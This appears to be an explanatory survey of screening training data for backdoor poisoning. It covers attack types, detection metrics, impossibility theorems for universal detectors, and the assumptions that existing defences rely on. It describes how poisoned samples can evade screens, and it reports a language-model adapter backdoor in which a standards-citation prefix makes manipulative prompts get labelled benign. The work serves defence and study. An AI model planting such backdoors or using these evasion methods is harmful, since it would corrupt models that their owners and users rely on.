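# Screening a Training Set for Backdoors When the Poisoned Samples Are Unknown

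## Backdoor poisoning and the three questions a screen must answer

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model that makes it give an answer chosen by an attacker whenever an input carries a certain mark. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally. An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping altered examples into the training set, so that the model learns the rule when its owner trains it in the ordinary way. This is called backdoor poisoning. A screen is any procedure that inspects a training set for such examples before or during training. The person running it usually does not know whether the set contains altered examples, which ones they are, or what the attacker wants from them.

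Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The trigger is the mark that activates the backdoor. The target class is the label the attacker wants for inputs carrying the trigger, and a source class is one whose members the attacker wants misclassified as the target class. A trigger can be an innocent-looking object in the scene. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chihuahua picture with a tennis ball pasted into it, added to a pet classifier's training set under the label "Abyssinian", a breed of cat. A trigger can also be a change in pixel values too slight for a person to notice, even a change to a single pixel.

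Suppose a training set contains several hundred pictures of airplanes, each with the same faint pattern and each labelled "bird". Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its average error over all the examples, including the altered ones. Thousands of ordinary, correctly labelled airplanes work against any general link between airplanes and "bird". But only the altered pictures have the pattern, so the network can reduce its error by treating the pattern as evidence for "bird". Its accuracy on ordinary pictures need not fall. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, attribute this to the overwhelming majority of clean examples and to the large capacity of deep networks, which lets them learn the extra rule.

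The airplane attack is a dirty-label attack because it gives the altered samples a false label. A clean-label attack alters pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. Some of these attacks also weaken the pictures' natural content so that the network relies more on the trigger. Checking these pictures against their labels reveals nothing wrong, and even careful inspection helps little. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned samples that had altered content and correct labels. They also cite a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million web images, by buying expired domains that the collection still linked to.

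### Why accuracy gives no warning

The natural check on a new classifier is its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs it classifies correctly. A backdoor shows up instead in the attack success rate, which only someone who has the trigger can measure. This rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class, normally excluding inputs that already belong to that class.

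Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, measured clean accuracy and attack success rate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack stamped a three-by-three square of bright pixels near the corner of 1% of the training images and changed their labels to the target class. Over five training runs, clean accuracy averaged 76.8%, against 77.9% for models trained on the untouched data, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. The attack success rate was 91.7%, against 3.9% for the models trained on untouched data. These networks were small and trained only briefly. Xiang and colleagues used stronger networks, which reach 90 to 92% accuracy on the same photographs. In their experiments, eighteen different attacks each succeeded at least 86% of the time, and none lowered clean accuracy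 by much more than one percentage point. A defender could not use even that drop to detect a backdoor, because measuring it requires a model trained on a clean copy of the same data, and a defender who had a clean copy would not need to screen the poisoned one.

Cruder sabotage does tend to show. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared backdoors with random label flipping, where the attacker simply gives a share of the samples wrong labels. They used much simpler models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 20% of the samples flipped, the accuracy of a logistic regression fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. With a backdoor in 20% of the samples it was 89.8%, and the attack success rate was 98.8%. (A random forest, a more robust kind of model, hardly reacted to the flipped labels either, so a steady accuracy is weak evidence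 of clean data even against crude attacks.)

### One attack in numbers

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class. Suppose an attacker adds 500 altered airplane images labeled "bird". The poisoning rate, the share of the whole training set that is poisoned, is 500 out of 50,500, or about 1%. The "bird" class now holds 5,500 images, about 9% of them poisoned. Many screens examine one class at a time, so the poisoned share of the class often matters more for them than the overall poisoning rate.

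The poisoned share of the target class can be much larger than the poisoned share of the dataset. For a dirty-label attack, Tamang gives the poisoned share of the target class as p/(q + p), where p is the share of the dataset the attacker poisons and q is the share the target class originally made up. At the same poisoning rate, this share therefore varies considerably with the number of classes and the number of targets.

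| Attack | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of each target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500 images added to one class | 1% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 of a class's own images altered, labels correct | 1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images relabelled into one class | 10% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images added, spread evenly over all ten classes | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 (500 images per class), 500 images added to one class | 1% | 50% |

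In the last row, the poisoned samples are half of their class, so a method that looks for a small minority within a class may not find them.

Suppose a screen flags 1,000 of the images labelled "bird", of which 450 are poisoned and 550 are clean. Its true positive rate, the share of poisoned samples that it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean samples that it flags, is 550 out of 50,000, or 1.1%, even though more than half of the flagged images are clean. Papers differ in the denominator they use for the false positive rate. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, divide by all clean samples, as here, while Xiang and colleagues divide by only the clean samples of the target class, which would make the rate in this example 11%. On a dataset with ten equal classes, two papers can therefore report false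 positive rates that differ tenfold for the same result.

Both rates apply to individual samples, whereas a false alarm is an error about a whole dataset, in which the screen declares an unpoisoned training set poisoned.

### What the defender has to work with

Xiang and colleagues consider a defender who trains the model, with full control of the training process and full access to the training set. No sample is guaranteed to be clean, and the defender has no separate clean dataset for comparison. The attacker can only contribute data. Qi and colleagues allow the attacker to manipulate up to half of the training set and to know the network's design, the training algorithm and the defences the defender may use. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it will face.

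Someone who receives only a finished model is in almost the opposite position. Xiang and colleagues describe such a user in their work on visible triggers, such as the owner of a phone app or the operator of an old industrial system whose training data is lost. This user has no training samples to search, but does have a small set of clean labelled images for probing the model. The defender who holds the training data has far more material but no clean set to compare it with. If poisoned images make the "bird" class look odd, this defender has never seen how the class looks without them.

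Some later work relaxes the assumption by giving the defender a small set of samples known to be clean. For CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues used from 250 to 2,000 such samples, and they suggest that a defender could photograph and label the images personally. Because these samples add to what the defender knows, results obtained with them do not carry over to a defender who has none.

### Three questions

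A screen may have to answer three questions. The dataset-level decision is whether the training set is poisoned. Target-class inference identifies the label the attacker is aiming at. Cleansing finds the suspect samples and removes them before the final training. Papers often report only one of these and call it "detection", which can make a method look more complete than it is.

Suppose a defender has answered the first question correctly and knows that the set of 50,500 images contains a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues call discarding the whole set practically infeasible. Deep networks need a great deal of data, so owners gather it from many sources. A replacement set would come from similar sources and need screening too. If owners rejected every suspect set, an attacker could also make them discard 50,000 clean images by adding 500 poisoned ones. Discarding most of the set is no better.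 Han and colleagues require a defence to stop the attack, keep accuracy close to what clean data would have given, and waste few samples. In their experiments, one rival method suppressed backdoors better than their own, but it did so by discarding so much data that the final model's accuracy fell below 50%.

Knowing the target class narrows the search from 50,500 images to 5,500, of which 5,000 are clean. Deleting the whole class would remove the backdoor, but the model would no longer learn to recognise birds. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that removing the right number of images from the right class does little to stop the attack unless those images are the poisoned ones. They removed as many images from each class as their screen had, but chose them at random. After retraining on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 93.6%, compared with 0.5% when the screen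 chose the images.

If the defender infers the wrong target class, cleansing does harm, as Xiang and colleagues note in a footnote. Suppose the inferred class is "truck", where every image is clean. The screen then removes only clean images and leaves all 500 poisoned birds in the training set. In tests by Yang and colleagues, SCAn, an older and well-regarded method, failed to identify the poisoned class in seven of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. In the other five, it found at least 90% of the poisoned samples and flagged virtually no clean ones, so an average over all twelve would not represent either group.

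Some methods skip the first two questions and go straight to the samples. They score every image for suspicion within its class and remove the highest scores, whatever the class. Every class has a most unusual tenth, even when none of its images are poisoned, so these methods also remove clean images. When Yang and colleagues switched off the step in their screen that picks out suspicious classes, the true positive rate barely changed, but the false positive rate rose from 2% or less to between 47% and 63%, depending on the dataset. On unpoisoned data, Tamang's clustering method flagged nothing in three of five CIFAR-10 runs and about 3% of the images in the other two. Whether those two runs count as false alarms depends on the rule used to decide from the flagged samples whether the dataset is poisoned, and that rule's error rate has to be measured separately, on unpoisoned sets.

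Even successful cleansing leaves some poisoned samples in the training set. In the example above, a true positive rate of 90% leaves 50 poisoned birds, and the defender can't tell from that percentage whether 50 are enough to keep the backdoor working. In one of the attacks by Xiang and colleagues, their screen found 83% of 500 poisoned images and missed 85. After the model was retrained on the remaining data, the trigger worked only 3.5% of the time. An imperfect screen can therefore be good enough, but confirming this required retraining the model and knowing the trigger.

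### Inspecting the data through a model

A few screening methods work on the raw data. A person can look at the pictures, or a program can compare pixel statistics across a class, which may expose a trigger that sits in exactly the same place in every poisoned image. Subtler triggers, and clean-label attacks in particular, are hard to detect from pixels alone, because natural pictures of birds differ from each other far more than a poisoned picture differs from its original.

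Most screens therefore examine the data through a network's features, the numbers it computes for an input in an inner layer, usually the last before the output. The final layer does little more than combine these numbers into a probability for each class. Two pictures that the network treats alike have similar features even if their pixels are very different. The network classifies both a poisoned airplane and a real bird as "bird", but it may compute that answer differently for each, and this difference may be visible in their features.

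Defenders normally train the network on the suspect data itself. Qi and colleagues found that most earlier work follows the same procedure, which they named the post-hoc workflow. The defender trains a model on the suspect set in the routine way, computes for every sample some characteristic that should differ between clean and poisoned samples, chooses a rule that separates the two, and applies it to the whole set. A model trained only for use in examining the data is called an inspection model.

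The screen is circular because the defender looks for the attack with an inspection model that the attacker's data helped to train. The screen works only if that model learns the backdoor in a way that leaves the expected trace. Qi and colleagues object that the defender cannot control either condition. The trace is often faint when the poisoning rate is low, and an adaptive attack can deliberately suppress it.

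The defender can let the inspection model learn the backdoor, study it and then delete it, because nobody has to deploy it. The defender also chooses the model's design, but the evidence suggests that it is hard to choose well. Xiang and colleagues tried three earlier screens with a wide and a narrow version of the same network. One screen detected nothing with the wide version but worked for most attacks with the narrow one. The other two did well on many attacks with the wide version and failed on most with the narrow one, even though the experimenters supplied the target class. A defender who does not know the attack has no obvious way of telling which network to trust.

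Qi and colleagues propose that the defender interfere with the training of the inspection model to force a difference between clean and poisoned samples, rather than wait for one to appear. Their method needs trusted clean samples. Han and colleagues instead train the network that supplies the features on a separate dataset, which the attacker has not touched. Because this network has never learned the trigger, its features may not set poisoned samples apart. Their method compensates with a small set of examples that an expert has verified, some as clean and some as poisoned. A defender who does not know whether the training set is poisoned will not have verified poisoned examples.

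A defender can also skip the separate inspection stage and screen during the final training run, for instance by setting aside samples that behave suspiciously in the early rounds and keeping the model from learning their trigger. This saves a round of training, but it ties the protection to one training algorithm and often to the network architecture it was tuned for. Qi and colleagues prefer cleansing because a defender can clean a dataset once, with a small network that needs little compute, and then train any model on the cleaned data.

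### When is a training set poisoned?

In some cases, the right answer to the dataset-level decision, whether a dataset is poisoned, is less clear than the discussion so far has suggested.

An attacker may poison too few samples for the attack to work. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) varied the number of poisoned samples used to train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed language model. The adapters labeled prompts as attempted manipulation or as benign. Lelle added manipulative prompts to 546 clean training examples. Each added prompt began with a reference to a technical standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", and carried the label "benign". With 5 such samples, the attack success rate was 0%, and Lelle describes the result as containing no functional backdoor. With 25, it was 100%. Clean accuracy was 97.4% with 5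 samples and 95.7% with 25, a difference of two prompts in a test set of 116. Between these counts, the outcome depended heavily on chance. The average success rate over three runs rose from 31% at 15 samples to 94% at 24, and around 22 samples some runs produced an effective backdoor and others did not.

The set with 5 altered samples is poisoned if "poisoned" means that somebody tampered with it, and a screen that finds those samples has made no mistake. If it means that training on the set produces a backdoor, the answer depends on the model and how it is trained. In Lelle's experiments, 5 poisoned samples produced no backdoor in a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, but gave a success rate of 58% in one with 7 billion. The size of the adapter also mattered, as 25 samples gave a success rate of about 53% with a smaller adapter and 100% with the standard one. Under a definition by effect,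 then, whether a dataset is poisoned depends partly on the training procedure, while a definition by origin makes the defender look for samples that may do no harm.

This bears on the advice to clean the data with a small network and then train a large one. If the small network is too weak to pick up the backdoor, its features may not reveal the poisoned samples, and the large network may then learn the backdoor from data the defender believes is clean. Lelle's adapters are very different from image classifiers, and the experiment did not test a screen of the training data, so this is only a risk to check for.

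Legitimate rare subgroups are a harder problem. A class of real photographs may contain a small cluster that differs from the rest, such as birds in flight among birds on branches, or near-copies of one picture. Tamang suspects, but has not confirmed, that clusters like these caused the 3% of flagged images in the two unpoisoned runs. Poisoned images can also resemble a legitimate subgroup. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) describe an attack with no trigger, in which the attacker takes pictures from a category the classifier doesn't include and gives them an existing label. With CIFAR-10, they removed one of the ten classes from the list and labelled all its images as one of the remaining nine. An ordinary accuracy test contains no pictures of the hidden class, so a model can score well on it and still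 assign such pictures to the class the attacker chose.

Such a hidden class could well look like any other subgroup in the features. The three authors observe that the existence of a cluster does not show whether it is a valid part of the class or a mislabelled intruder. Whether lorries labelled "car" are an attack or a labelling policy depends on whether the owner's definition of a car excludes them, and that definition is not in the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this difficulty for triggers that look just like naturally occurring features.

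Finally, there may be several target classes. In an all-to-all attack, the same trigger sends each class to the next one on the list, airplanes to cars, cars to birds and so on. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) presents an attack on every class at once that needs far fewer samples than separate attacks would, and existing defences proved ineffective against it. Target-class inference usually assumes that one class will stand out from the others. The SCR screen of Yang and colleagues compares each class with the median of all classes, so they restrict their claims to a single target. Cleansing may suffer too, because according to *FLARE* (2024), earlier methods relied on the link between trigger and target being easier to learn than the natural content of the pictures, which tends to hold for one target class but can fail in all-to-all attacks.

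The assumption of a single outlier can fail badly when every class is attacked. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) reports such a failure, though the detector it describes checks finished models rather than training sets. The detector looks for outliers among the classes. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes under attack, it scored 0.14 and 0.21 on two groups of models, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No class is an outlier if they are all abnormal in the same way. Also, if the attacker in the running example spread the same 500 images over ten labels, the poisoned share of each class would fall from 9% to 1%.

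## Why no screen can work against every attack

A screen can fail because it is poorly designed or because the data contains no evidence that would distinguish poisoned samples from clean ones. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that a detector meant for every kind of data and every attack must sometimes fail for the second reason. Khaddaj and colleagues reached a similar conclusion differently, arguing that a trigger can be identical to an ordinary feature of the images. Both arguments rest on assumptions that may not hold for real data and real attackers.

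### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues treat deciding whether a dataset is poisoned as a guessing game. Clean samples, each a picture with its label, come from a distribution P₀. The attacker replaces a share γ of them (the poisoning rate) with samples from a second distribution, P_b, so a poisoned set follows the mixture P₁ = γP_b + (1 − γ)P₀. The detector receives N samples, all from P₀ or all from P₁ with equal probability, and must decide which. Its risk, R, is the probability of a wrong answer, which is the average of its chances of raising a false alarm and of missing an attack. Pure guessing has a risk of 1/2.

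How well any detector can do depends on how far apart the distributions are. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same sample. Suppose one clean picture in a thousand has a certain faint pattern by chance, and every poisoned picture has it. The probabilities of the pattern, 0.001 and 1, differ by 0.999, so the distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is at least 0.999.

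The paper then compares four types of detector:

- Type 0 receives the trained model and M trusted clean samples.
- Type 1 receives the training set itself and M trusted clean samples.
- Type 2 receives the training set and the complete clean distribution P₀.
- Type 3 receives the training set, P₀ and P_b, which amounts to knowing the attack.

Type 1 is the screening problem, and a defender without trusted clean samples is a Type 1 detector with M = 0. Each type can do whatever the one before it can, because a Type 1 detector can train the model and a Type 2 detector can draw as many clean samples as it needs. So if a task is impossible for Type 2, it is also impossible for Types 0 and 1.

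Lemma 1 gives the limit for Type 3:

R ≥ 1/2 − (1/2) · TV(P₀ᴺ, P₁ᴺ) ≥ 1/2 − (γN/2) · TV(P₀, P_b)

Here P₀ᴺ and P₁ᴺ are the distributions of whole datasets of N samples. A detector that picks whichever of the two makes the data more probable reaches the first limit exactly. In the second limit, γN is the expected number of poisoned samples. With 500 of them, even a defender who knows the attack cannot reduce the risk to 10% unless the distance between P₀, the distribution of clean samples, and P_b, the distribution of poisoned ones, is at least 0.0016.

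Such attacks would make the problem trivially unsolvable, so Pichler and colleagues exclude them by requiring TV(P₀, P_b) ≥ 1 − β for some small β. The faint pattern just satisfies this for β = 0.001, and a defender who knew the pattern could easily detect the poisoning. About 50 of 50,000 clean pictures would have the pattern, compared with about 550 after an attacker added 500 more.

### How much data a universal detector would need

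The trouble starts when the defender does not know which pattern to count. Theorem 1 concerns a Type 2 detector whose risk stays at or below α for every pair of distributions that meets the distance condition. If |X| is the number of different samples that could possibly occur, such a detector needs

N ≥ −L/2 + √(L²/4 + (β|X| − 1) · L), where L = log(1/(2α))

For large |X| this is roughly √(β|X|L), so the required training set size grows with the square root of the number of possible samples. If that number is infinite and β is above zero, α can only be 1/2. Then for any detector, there is some clean distribution and some attack on it for which the detector does no better than chance.

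The proof uses an attack built from ordinary samples. Suppose a million different samples are possible, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker draws 1,000 of them at random as a pool and takes every poisoned sample from this pool. The distance condition holds for β = 0.001, because a poisoned sample is certain to belong to the pool and a clean one has at most a 0.1% chance. Because the pool came from the clean distribution, a training set in which no member of the pool appears twice is statistically the same as a clean one to anyone who does not know the pool. Repeats are the only possible clue, and they are rare when the pool is much larger than N². For a pool of size B, the risk averaged over all random pools is at least ½ · exp(−N²/(B − N)), which is 45% for ten samples and a pool of 1,000. For at least one pool, the detector's risk must be at least as high as this average. Cleansing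 would do no better on a set without repeats, because the samples from the pool are statistically no different from the rest.

Pichler and colleagues calculated the bound for several datasets, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images. A universal detector would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training samples, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. For Adult, a table of census records, the bound is about 10⁹. Only the smallest tables have enough rows to meet the bound. Iris, a table of flower measurements, has about 2.2 million possible combinations of values, and its bound is about 60 samples. Iris has 150 rows, so the theorem does not rule out a universal detector for it, but does not provide one either.

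The number of trusted clean samples, M, does not appear in the bound. A Type 2 detector already has the whole clean distribution, which M samples can only approximate. Collecting more clean data therefore cannot overcome the limit on universal detectors.

### A detector that checks one direction

The pool attack contains no trigger, so the paper adds a small example in which the poisoning does change a classifier. Points in a plane labelled +1 scatter around (1, 1), and those labelled −1 scatter around (−1, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. The best classifier predicts +1 when the coordinates sum to more than zero.

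The detector uses a fixed, nearly horizontal direction, v = (0.981, 0.196). It multiplies each point by its label, which moves both clean clusters to (1, 1), and measures how far the result lies along v. For clean data, these measurements follow a bell curve centred on 1.177. The detector flags the dataset if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of fit, rejects that fit.

An attacker who knows v shifts some of the points and flips their labels. For example, a point at (1, 1) labelled +1 ends up near (−1.7, 2.5) labelled −1. The shift reflects each measurement across 1.177, the centre of the bell curve, so the distribution of the measurements stays the same. With half of 150 samples poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24, far too high to raise an alarm, although the classifier's boundary had moved.

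The attack is invisible only along v. Once multiplied by their labels, the poisoned points gather near (1.7, −2.5), which is seven standard deviations from the clean points on the vertical axis. If the detector had checked that axis, the attacker would have chosen a different shift. The attack poses little threat in a plane, where a defender can check every direction. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, and 50,000 samples are far too few to check every direction there.

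### When few samples are possible

Theorem 2 gives a positive result for small alphabets, as statisticians call the set of possible samples. A Type 2 detector with risk no higher than α exists whenever

α > 2|X| · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²)

The detector counts how often each possible sample occurs, compares these frequencies with P₀, and raises an alarm if their total variation distance is at least γ(1 − β)/2. With ten possible samples, a poisoning rate of 10%, and α and β as before, about 26,500 training samples are enough. For Iris, the same formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁵, while the minimum from Theorem 1 is about 60. Between these two sizes, neither theorem establishes whether detection is possible. The alarm threshold also depends on γ, so the defender has to assume a minimum share of the data that an attacker will poison.

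### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues start from robust statistics, the study of data that may be partly corrupt. Guarantees in that field depend on knowing how the clean data is distributed, for instance that it roughly follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. They argue that without one, looking for a trigger is no different from looking for any other feature of the data, such as a hat or a background. They support this with demonstrations rather than a theorem.

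In one demonstration, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the label "cat". Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat. Cats in hats occur in real photographs and the labels are correct, so it is hard to say on what basis a screen should reject these images.

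The other demonstration requires no tampering with the training data. Pasting a tennis ball into a picture can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball". Deer antlers reportedly have the same effect in CIFAR-10, pushing pictures of other animals and objects towards "deer". By most definitions these are backdoors, but a screen that flagged ImageNet as poisoned because of them would be raising a false alarm.

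Natural triggers are common. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that made an ordinary ImageNet model misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. The patch looked something like the eye and beak of a junco. In one round of TrojAI, a competition in detecting backdoored models, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones.

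The same work does offer a partial way to tell planted triggers from natural ones. For two classes, the method finds the smallest set of internal features that swaps the model's answers when those features are swapped between pictures of the two classes. It then does the same for pictures with and without the suspected trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is made up of features that normally separate the classes, and the method counts it as natural. Adding this check to an existing scanner removed 78 to 100% of the false positives, but the scanner missed up to 30% more of the planted backdoors. The check also needs clean samples of every class and assumes that planted triggers use features foreign to the two classes. An attacker who exaggerated a feature that already separates them, such as the junco's beak, would probably get past it.

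A poisoned sample can also be unnatural even when its trigger is natural. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched ImageNet and another public collection for objects that often appear beside other objects and could serve as triggers. To turn a pencil into a trigger, an attacker would take the existing pictures of tables with pencils on them and relabel them "chair". The images are unchanged, but anyone who checks the labels can see that they are wrong. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes backdoors as false correlations that an attacker adds between a feature and a class. Here the false correlation is between pencils and the label "chair", and a defender who knows what chairs look like can recognise it. The hat attack doesn't have this weakness because its labels are correct.

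### May the data follow any distribution?

In the hard case behind Theorem 1, every possible sample is equally likely. A CIFAR-10 dataset like this would be coloured noise, because almost none of the 256³⁰⁷² possible pictures show anything recognisable. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the variation in the real CIFAR-10 images can be described with 13 to 26 independent variables, depending on the estimator's settings, even though each picture consists of 3,072 numbers.

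As a rough illustration, suppose each of those variables had ten distinguishable levels. With 13 variables, there would be 10¹³ possible pictures, and the bound in Theorem 1 would drop from 10³⁶⁹⁷ to about 127,000 training samples. With 26 variables, the bound would be about 4 × 10¹¹. The choice of ten levels is arbitrary, and the defender would also have to know which pictures are possible. Still, the astronomical numbers clearly come from counting noise as possible pictures. The obstacle remains, since even 127,000 samples is more than twice the size of CIFAR-10.

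Restricting the possible distributions also makes trusted clean samples useful again. Pichler and colleagues connect their problem to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs that do not come from the same source as the training data. If a detector can learn to do this from clean samples for every distribution under consideration, then a Type 1 detector with enough clean samples can perform arbitrarily close to a Type 3 detector, which knows the attack.

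Whether a detector can learn to tell clean inputs from foreign ones depends on the assumptions. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved several impossibility theorems for this task but observed that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that a detector can learn the task if clean and foreign inputs are always at least a fixed distance apart, though the number of clean samples it needs may vary with the distribution. If the clean data also lies within a region of limited size, the same number of samples is enough for every distribution. They also found that it is not enough for clean and foreign inputs never to coincide. These results concern single inputs, so they do not carry over directly to the theorem of Pichler and colleagues,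 which requires learnability for whole datasets. It is also doubtful that inputs with faint triggers stay a minimum distance from clean ones, at least when distance is measured in pixels.

### Who moves last?

In Theorem 1, the defender chooses a detector first, and the data and attack are then chosen to defeat it. Pichler and colleagues justify this order by arguing that only the attacker can adapt to the other side. With poisoned data, arguably only the defender can. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studied tools that alter people's photographs before they post them, so that facial recognition systems trained on the photographs fail to recognise them. (The "attackers" here are people protecting their privacy.) Once a company has copied a picture, its owner can no longer change the alteration, but the company can still choose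 how to train. Fawkes, a tool released in July 2020, was ineffective against a recognition model released in March 2021. Likewise, a defender who keeps a suspect training set can screen it again with newer methods, though this does not protect a model already in use.

Choosing the screen after the attacker has acted defeats attacks tuned to one particular screen, such as the attack on the direction v, but Theorem 1 still applies. The attacker in the proof picks the pool at random and doesn't need to know anything about the detector, so choosing the detector afterwards doesn't help unless the defender has some information about the attack. In the facial recognition experiments, the company could get this information by running the public tools on its own photographs, and with these examples it detected altered pictures almost perfectly. In the terms of Pichler and colleagues, it had moved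 from Type 1 towards Type 3.

Whether defence is possible also depends on what the attacker may choose. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which the attacker changes a function's output on one input, the trigger, and on very few others. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and must say which. If the attacker picks the trigger, defence is impossible, because either function could equally well be the original. If the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has settled on the original function, a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time, provided that the two functions differ rarely enough, given how complex the allowed functions are. A real poisoner does pick the trigger, and the defender in this game judges single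 inputs to a finished model rather than a training set, so the result is more useful for understanding what lets a defender distinguish the two cases than for judging what a screen can do.

### Must the attack succeed?

The proof of Theorem 1 also does not require the attack to make the trained model misbehave. The poison consists of ordinary samples with ordinary labels, so if "poisoned" means that training produces a backdoor, such a set may not be poisoned. An attacker who wants a working backdoor has to teach the network a rule, and the samples used to teach it must have something in common. Khaddaj and colleagues rely on this shared feature in their own detection algorithm, which assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

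It is not known whether a successful backdoor must leave a trace that a defender can find. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker cannot use the labels of poisoned data to install a trigger that works like a digital signature, easy to produce with a secret key but impossible for anyone else to work out. Training installs the trigger rule only if it can learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. But the defender's examples must show which inputs carry the trigger, and someone screening an unknown training set has no such examples. Kaneko claims the result only for reconstructing the trigger rule, not for detecting that a backdoor exists.

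Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, showed that a successful attack can avoid leaving one particular kind of trace. The proof concerns kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts by comparing an input with the training samples and that serves as a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. The trace is curvature, a measure of how sharply the model's error responds to small changes in an input that carries the trigger. Let r be the distance from that input to the poisoned training samples, and ℓ the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. For a common choice of kernel,

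curvature = (r²/ℓ⁴) · (effect of the poison on the prediction)²

As r shrinks, the effect stays close to its maximum while the curvature goes to zero. Halving a small r cuts the curvature to about a quarter. In experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks also began to work at poisoning rates too low for the trace to be visible. However, the proof assumes that the poisoned samples form one tight cluster, which a screen that examines the samples themselves might find.

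No one has yet proved that a working poisoning attack can evade every efficient detector. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that no earlier poisoning attack comes with such a guarantee. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can plant a backdoor, but leaves provably undetectable triggers as an open problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect under standard cryptographic assumptions, but their attacker trains the model. They suspected that poisoning the data would not produce such backdoors.

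### What existing defences assume

Theorem 1 rules out a single detector for all distributions and all attacks, but not a detector for a narrower range of them. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that published methods detect particular attacks, though they complain that hardly any of this work reports false positives on clean models. They advise making the assumptions specific. Khaddaj and colleagues reviewed the existing defences and found four assumptions, often unstated, each of which can fail.

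| Assumption | How defences use it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples lie apart in a network's features | They look for outliers among the features | An attacker who knows the defence makes the poisoned samples blend in |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | They search for triggers of that form | The attacker uses a different one, such as a hat |
| Poisoned samples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | They look for samples that do not help the model classify the rest | Suitably built clean-label attacks do help |
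| Features too common for the attacker to outnumber are enough for accurate classification | They combine several models so that a limited number of altered samples cannot change the answer | Many useful features are rare, so the guarantee covers few poisoned samples unless accuracy suffers |

The first three assumptions concern the attack, so an attacker can try to break them by changing its design. The fourth concerns the clean data, which the attacker doesn't control, but Khaddaj and colleagues think it is unrealistic for real datasets. Breaking an assumption may have drawbacks for the attacker, such as a less reliable trigger or the need for more poisoned samples. A screen that relies on separation in the features can therefore still be worth running, even though some attacks are known to avoid that separation.

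## Finding poisoned samples as a separate group in the network's features

The best-known screens assume that poisoned and clean samples lie apart in a network's features, the first assumption listed by Khaddaj and colleagues. Researchers call this latent separability, and it concerns one class at a time. Under this assumption, the samples labelled with the target class form two groups, one clean and one poisoned, which a rule can separate using only their features.

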